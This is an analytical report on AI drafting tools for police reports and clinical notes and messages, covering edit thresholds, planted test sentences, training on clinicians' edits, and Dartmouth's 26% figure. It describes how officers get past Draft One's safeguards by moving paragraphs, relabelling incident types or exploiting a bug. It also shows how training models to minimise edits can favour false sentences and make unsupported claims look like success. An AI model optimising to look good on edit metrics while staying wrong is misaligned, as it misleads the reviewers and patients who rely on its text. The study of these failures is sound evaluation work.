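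*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) gives an example from an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had threatened a woman's life, but in the body-camera footage the woman said there had been no threats. An officer could correct this by adding one word, changing "had made threats" to "had made no threats".

Correcting a one-word error in a 300-word draft changes about 0.3% of it. If the department blocked reports with less than 10% changed, the officer would have to change another 29 words, even if the rest of the draft was perfect. An officer who missed the error could submit the report after moving a 30-word paragraph. If the department used another company's records system, the officer could move the paragraph back after pasting the text into that system.

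Officers can also reach the threshold by filling in placeholders. An officer who fills in six of them with five words each adds 30 words, or 10% of a 300-word draft, without changing any of the AI's sentences. These additions may be useful, but they don't show that the officer checked anything else.

The requirement also becomes harder to justify as the software improves. An officer may meet the threshold on a draft with many errors just by correcting them, but on a draft with few, the officer must mostly change text that was already right, and each of those changes could introduce a mistake.

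An officer may not even be able to check the draft against the footage. When a department creates a new user role in Axon's system, people in that role can by default read transcripts and use Draft One but cannot play the recordings. Unless an administrator changes this, an officer in that role could meet a 40% threshold but could not hear that the transcript had dropped the word "no".

The requirement is still useful because it prevents an officer from submitting the draft exactly as the software wrote it, and it may prompt them to add what they saw or smelled. Unlike the block, the warning lets an officer who has checked a good draft submit it without making pointless changes.

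However, a department that uses the block can no longer learn much from its edit rates. With a 20% threshold, every submitted report will have at least 20% of its words changed and the unedited share will be zero, however carefully officers read. The distribution could still be informative. If most reports fell between 20% and 22%, officers would probably be editing only until the software let them submit.

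### Planting absurd sentences

Draft One's other test, the planted absurd sentences described in the first section, is meant to make officers read the draft. Besides the squirrel spies, Axon's examples include a criminal who must walk the plank in a community pool and a suspect whose fate depends on a game of rock-paper-scissors. The sentences appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report, so an officer who read the preview has to look at the text again.

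This test is better than the minimum change requirement at making officers look through the whole draft, because the software scatters the sentences throughout it. But someone who had never seen the footage could remove the rock-paper-scissors sentence and leave in the false statement about threats.

More plausible errors would test fact-checking better, but they would also be more dangerous if the software failed to block them. A planted false confession that reached a prosecutor could send someone to prison, while a planted squirrel would be embarrassing. EFF found that Axon had told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

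A department could also use the planted sentences to estimate how often officers fail to read the draft. It would need to count the reports that officers tried to submit with a planted sentence still in them, because the final versions no longer contain any. If there were 30 such reports out of 200, officers had probably not read the whole draft in at least those 30 cases. The audit entries in Axon's guide cover requests for drafts, signed acknowledgements, changes to settings and the handling of stored drafts, but not failed attempts to submit.

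### How departments and officers respond

No published study appears to compare how officers edit with and without these settings. Most of the available evidence is about whether departments want them.

Many agencies did not use the planted errors, at least at first. In *Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." By default, Draft One also does not write reports about felonies or arrests, but Axon executives said that agencies were rapidly turning off such restrictions and that most were using the software for all incidents.

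One reason may be time. Departments buy the software to save officers' time, but according to Fradella and White, a randomised trial of 85 officers and 755 reports in one police department found that officers who used it wrote their reports no faster. Requiring officers to rewrite 40% of each draft would make a time saving even less likely.

Outsiders also have difficulty finding out which departments use the edit settings. When EFF asked police departments for their Draft One configurations, some provided them and others claimed an exemption under public-records laws. A department's own administrators can see when someone changed a setting, because the software logs the change.

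Axon expects some officers to work around its rules. Its guide explains that the audit trail can reveal when an officer changes the incident type to get a draft after the software refuses to write one for the original type. This workaround involves a different safeguard, and the guide does not report how often officers use it. Still, an officer willing to enter the wrong incident type would probably be willing to move a paragraph.

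California's rule on keeping first drafts makes it possible to test the minimum change requirement. A department could turn the requirement on for half of its officers, chosen at random, and compare the first drafts and signed reports with the footage. If the requirement works, officers in that group should correct a larger share of the errors, rather than only change more words.

### Low edit rates as a selling point

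Under Draft One's thresholds, a low edit rate is a warning, but companies and researchers often treat it as a sign of success. According to Fradella and White, officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of their reports themselves. Knowtex, the ambient scribe company, says clinicians keep about 98% of the text it drafts.

The 30% figure quoted earlier could also become a target. Tim Burdick, a family physician, guessed that drafts help substantially only when physicians edit less than that share of the content, and he told Dartmouth that changing 75% of a message may take more time and energy than writing it from scratch. A police department with a 40% threshold therefore requires more editing than Burdick thinks a worthwhile draft should need.

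Burdick's figure is a reasonable goal for developers, but it would be risky as a target for clinicians. Suppose a hospital asked physicians to keep their edits below 30%. A physician who usually changes 35% could comply by reading less carefully, which would leave more errors in messages to patients, or by starting from a blank reply whenever the draft looked poor, which would remove the worst drafts from the data. Either would make the software look better. This is a prediction, since none of the studies described here followed clinicians with such a target.

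### Treating edits as a cost

Developers can also train models to need less editing. In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed treating edit distance as the cost that a draft imposes on its user. The aim is to minimise the total over many drafts:

Total cost = distance(draft 1, final 1) + distance(draft 2, final 2) + …

The method tries to use past edits to infer the user's preferences, such as shorter sentences or a warmer tone, and apply them to later drafts. Jeong and colleagues note that Gao's team studied tasks such as summarising news articles and writing emails, with a single simulated user making repeated edits.

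The approach makes sense for those tasks. Someone who wants an email to sound friendlier is the best judge of whether it does, so a draft they leave unedited has probably succeeded. A clinician is a much less reliable judge of a note's accuracy, because they can miss a wrong dose.

Other researchers have trained models directly on edited text. In 2023, Yao and colleagues used clinicians' edits to summaries of patient visits. Jeong and colleagues point out that this work assumed every edit was suitable for training, and they set out to test that.

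### Training on raw and filtered edits

Jeong and colleagues were mainly concerned about ungrounded edits, which add information the drafting model never had. They estimate that these edits affect more than 45% of edited notes. If a clinician adds a kidney result that arrived after the visit, a model trained on the edited note may learn that notes should contain kidney results and may invent one when it has none to report.

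The experiment, published in November 2026, used records of 5,821 hospital admissions from the public MIMIC-III collection. It had four steps:

1. Three small open models drafted a summary of each hospital stay from the patient's earlier notes.
2. GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary that a clinician had originally written.
3. GPT-5.5 also labelled the edits, and the researchers produced filtered versions of the summaries by undoing those they did not want.
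4. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the edited summaries, which means they trained it further to produce similar text.

The researchers used two filters. The first undid ungrounded clinical edits, and the second also undid personal edits, which reflect one clinician's taste. To undo an edit, they removed any text it had added and restored any text it had deleted.

The table shows the effect of training on unfiltered edits. The agreement score, MEDCON, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the medical terms in a summary match those in the clinician's version. The accuracy score runs from 1 to 5 and measures how accurately the summary reflects the patient's notes.

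| Model | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

All three models' outputs became more similar to what clinicians had written, but they also made more claims that the notes did not support. Accuracy and two other measures of factual support fell by statistically significant amounts for every model. A company that tracked only agreement with clinicians would have seen a large improvement and missed the decline in factual support.

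Filtering out the ungrounded edits preserved much of the gain in agreement, with little or no loss of factual support. When the researchers removed only some of the ungrounded edits, factual support improved steadily with the share removed, while agreement hardly changed. The result is more impressive because the trained models also wrote longer summaries, which gave them more chances to be wrong. Qwen's average summary grew from 109 words to 220 with the first filter.

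Removing personal edits as well gave Qwen and Llama their highest scores for factual support, but their agreement with clinicians improved less. Some of the edits labelled as personal may have been useful, and the labels were unreliable (see the section on automatic classification).

Eight nurse practitioners then compared summaries from 10 admissions, without knowing which model had written each one. The table shows how the trained models' summaries compared with the untrained models'.

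| Training data | Factual support equal or better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | 90% | 10% |
| Both filters | 60% | 40% |
| Raw edits | 20% or less | 80% |

These percentages come from so few admissions that the 80% could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. They support the main finding that raw edits do harm, but they can't show which filter is better.

The edits were semi-synthetic. A language model made them, but the facts it added came from real clinicians' summaries. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of the edits and judged them all reasonable. Real clinicians are in a hurry, though, and would probably make fewer changes. The gaps in MIMIC-III mentioned earlier could also affect the factual support scores.

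The two lead researchers did the work as interns at Abridge, the ambient scribe company, and most of the others are affiliated with it. Abridge could benefit from a way to train models on its customers' edits. But the warning about raw edits is not obviously convenient for a company that collects them, and the experiment used public patient data, which makes the findings easier for others to test.

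Training on summaries that clinicians had written without any AI draft had similar effects, which suggests that the problem is not specific to editing. The problem depends on whether the text contains facts that the model could not have known.

### What models learn from errors that reviewers miss

Filtering addresses the facts that reviewers add, but not the errors they leave in. Suppose an ambient scribe writes "Continue tacrolimus" after a visit at which the doctor stopped the drug, and the doctor signs the note without noticing. There is then no edit to filter, and the error's effect on the model depends on how the company trains it.

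| Training method | Effect of the missed error |
|---|---|
| Minimise edit distance | The error costs nothing, so training treats it as a success |
| Imitate the signed document | The model learns to reproduce the error |
| Prefer the signed document to the draft | The error is in both, so there is little to learn from it |

Minimising edit distance can even favour a false sentence over a true one. Suppose the software writes the false sentence "Continue tacrolimus" and physicians correct it a third of the time, about as often as they caught the errors in the messaging simulation described in the previous section. The correction changes one word, so the average edit distance is 0.33 words. If the software instead writes a true but clumsy sentence, and half of the physicians change four words to improve it, the average is two words, six times that of the false sentence.

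A missing fact doesn't count as an edit unless the reviewer notices and adds it, but if the reviewer deletes a true detail as unnecessary, every deleted word counts. A model trained to avoid edits could therefore learn to leave out details that some clinicians want and others cut.

Training on edits could still make documents more accurate overall, because it removes the errors that reviewers catch. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, 100 contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 100 contain a subtle error, which they catch 20% of the time. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones.

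| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors in drafts | 100 | 10 |
| Subtle errors in drafts | 100 | 80 |
| Errors corrected | 110 | 25 |
| Errors retained | 90 | 65 |

Corrections fall by 77%, but retained errors fall by only 28%, so the signed documents improve much less than the edit data suggest. The errors that remain after training are harder to find, so the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 55% to 28% even if they read as carefully as before.

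If reviewers saw so few mistakes that they stopped checking, all 90 remaining errors would reach the signed documents, the same number as before the training. Because reviewers would make no corrections, the software would appear perfect on a dashboard.

This argument is partly an inference. The messaging simulation showed that physicians can miss most of the errors in AI drafts, and Jeong and colleagues showed that models can learn to make unsupported claims from edited text. But their simulated editor had a clinician's summary to copy from and was not designed to miss errors as a tired doctor might. No published study appears to have trained a model on real reviewers' edits and then counted the errors left in the documents those reviewers signed.

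### Dartmouth's estimate of editing load

One way to avoid learning from missed errors is to compare the draft with a reply written by someone who never saw it. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* does this for patient messages, using the sentence-matching method described in the section on edit distance.

An example from Dartmouth shows the advantage. A 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI's reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A physician given the AI's draft might have sent it unchanged, and it would have counted as a success in the edit data. Comparing the draft with the physician's own reply shows that it left out the most important question.

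The method calculates three scores from the amount of matching content (M), the expected additions (A) and the expected deletions (X):

- Recall = M ÷ (M + A), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains
- Precision = M ÷ (M + X), the share of the draft that the clinician would keep
- Edit-F1 = 2M ÷ (2M + A + X), which combines the two

The model that does the matching agreed with human experts 96% of the time. The researchers treat edit-F1 as the expected reduction in editing, assuming additions and deletions take equal effort. The reported 26% reduction comes from the highest score, 0.26.

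The 26% comes from a formula that compares editing the draft with deleting all of it and then writing the whole reply. Few clinicians would do that, since they could start with a blank message. The figure is easy to misread as a saving compared with writing the reply from scratch.

The difference is large. The best model had a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.20. If clinicians' replies to a batch of messages contained 100 sentences, the drafts would supply 43 of them and clinicians would have to write the other 57. But the drafts would contain 215 sentences, so clinicians would also have to delete 172.

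| Approach | Sentences written | Sentences deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the drafts | 57 | 172 | 229 |
| Delete the drafts and start again | 100 | 215 | 315 |
| Start with a blank reply | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Editing the drafts takes 27% fewer changes than deleting them and starting again, which is close to the reported 26%. But it takes more than twice as many changes as starting with a blank reply. The drafts could still save time, because deleting a sentence is usually quicker than writing one. By these figures, though, deleting would have to take less than a quarter of the effort of writing, before counting the time spent reading the draft.

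### TADPOLE and the 26% figure

The Dartmouth researchers also developed a training method called TADPOLE (Thematic Agentic Direct Preference Optimization for Learning Enhancement). They identified eight themes in clinicians' replies, such as empathy, questions about symptoms and plans in case things get worse. AI agents, each designed for one theme, improved example replies. The researchers then trained small models to prefer the improved replies to the originals.

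The table shows the share of replies that contained each theme, according to an automatic classifier.

| Theme | Clinicians | Models before adaptation | Models after TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Care coordination | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 99% |

TADPOLE brought the models much closer to clinicians on the first three themes. The models asked more questions and proposed fewer tests and treatments. But they moved further from clinicians on care coordination and empathy, which they had already included too often.

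The 26% came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model, not from TADPOLE, and only after the researchers described the eight themes in Gemini's prompt. Without that description, Gemini scored 0.23. The best TADPOLE model, which was much smaller, scored 0.25. That is a good result for a model that a hospital can run on its own computers, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the same score without any adaptation. Newer models have since replaced both commercial systems.

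These scores come from 100 partly synthetic messages, because the researchers did not send real patients' messages to commercial models. On 300 real messages, the small models' average score rose from 0.10 before TADPOLE to 0.14 after it.

Publicity for the study changed the meaning of the 26% figure. When the study appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Dartmouth's announcement credited the 26% to adapting AI to individual physicians. It also said the team had applied TADPOLE to six commercial models. In the paper, however, the researchers trained three small open models with TADPOLE and only changed the prompts of the other three. They describe adapting models to individual clinicians as future work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) repeated the claim about six models but noted that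 the announcement reported no prospective measurement of clinicians' time.

No clinician edited the drafts in practice, because the hospital network did not allow the models to be used for live messages. The researchers plan to study how long doctors actually spend editing.

### Proposed safeguards

Jeong and colleagues recommend removing ungrounded edits before training and accepting a gain in agreement with clinicians only if factual support does not fall. The second rule would have exposed the harm in their experiment, so it is useful even for a company that doesn't filter its data.

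The filter can put a model's errors back into the training data. Suppose a draft invents a diagnosis of diabetes, and the clinician changes it to prediabetes because of a test result that wasn't in the model's input. The edit is ungrounded, so undoing it would restore the invented diagnosis. Deleting the sentence or leaving out the whole note would be safer.

Errors that reviewers miss need a different remedy, because someone has to find them first. A company could have auditors check a random sample of signed documents against the recordings and correct them, then train the model on the corrected versions. It should keep a separate audited sample out of the training data and judge each new model by its errors on that sample. The company could then use edit rates as one piece of evidence about the model instead of training the model to lower them.

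Another option is to have AI draft less of the text. Where clinicians disagree about what to write, the Dartmouth researchers suggest replacing some drafted content with "nudges", such as a reminder to consider a backup plan. Stanley, who opposes AI-drafted police reports, proposes that officers record their own account aloud and let software transcribe and tidy it, with the department keeping the audio. In both cases a person supplies the content, so a reviewer can't approve an AI's version by doing nothing.

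Police departments should also keep edits made under a minimum change requirement out of training data. Axon's project on agencies' preferred style, described earlier, looks for changes that appear in more than 60% of an agency's reports. If most officers met the requirement by deleting the same harmless introduction, the software could learn to leave it out, and officers would then have to delete something else to meet the requirement.
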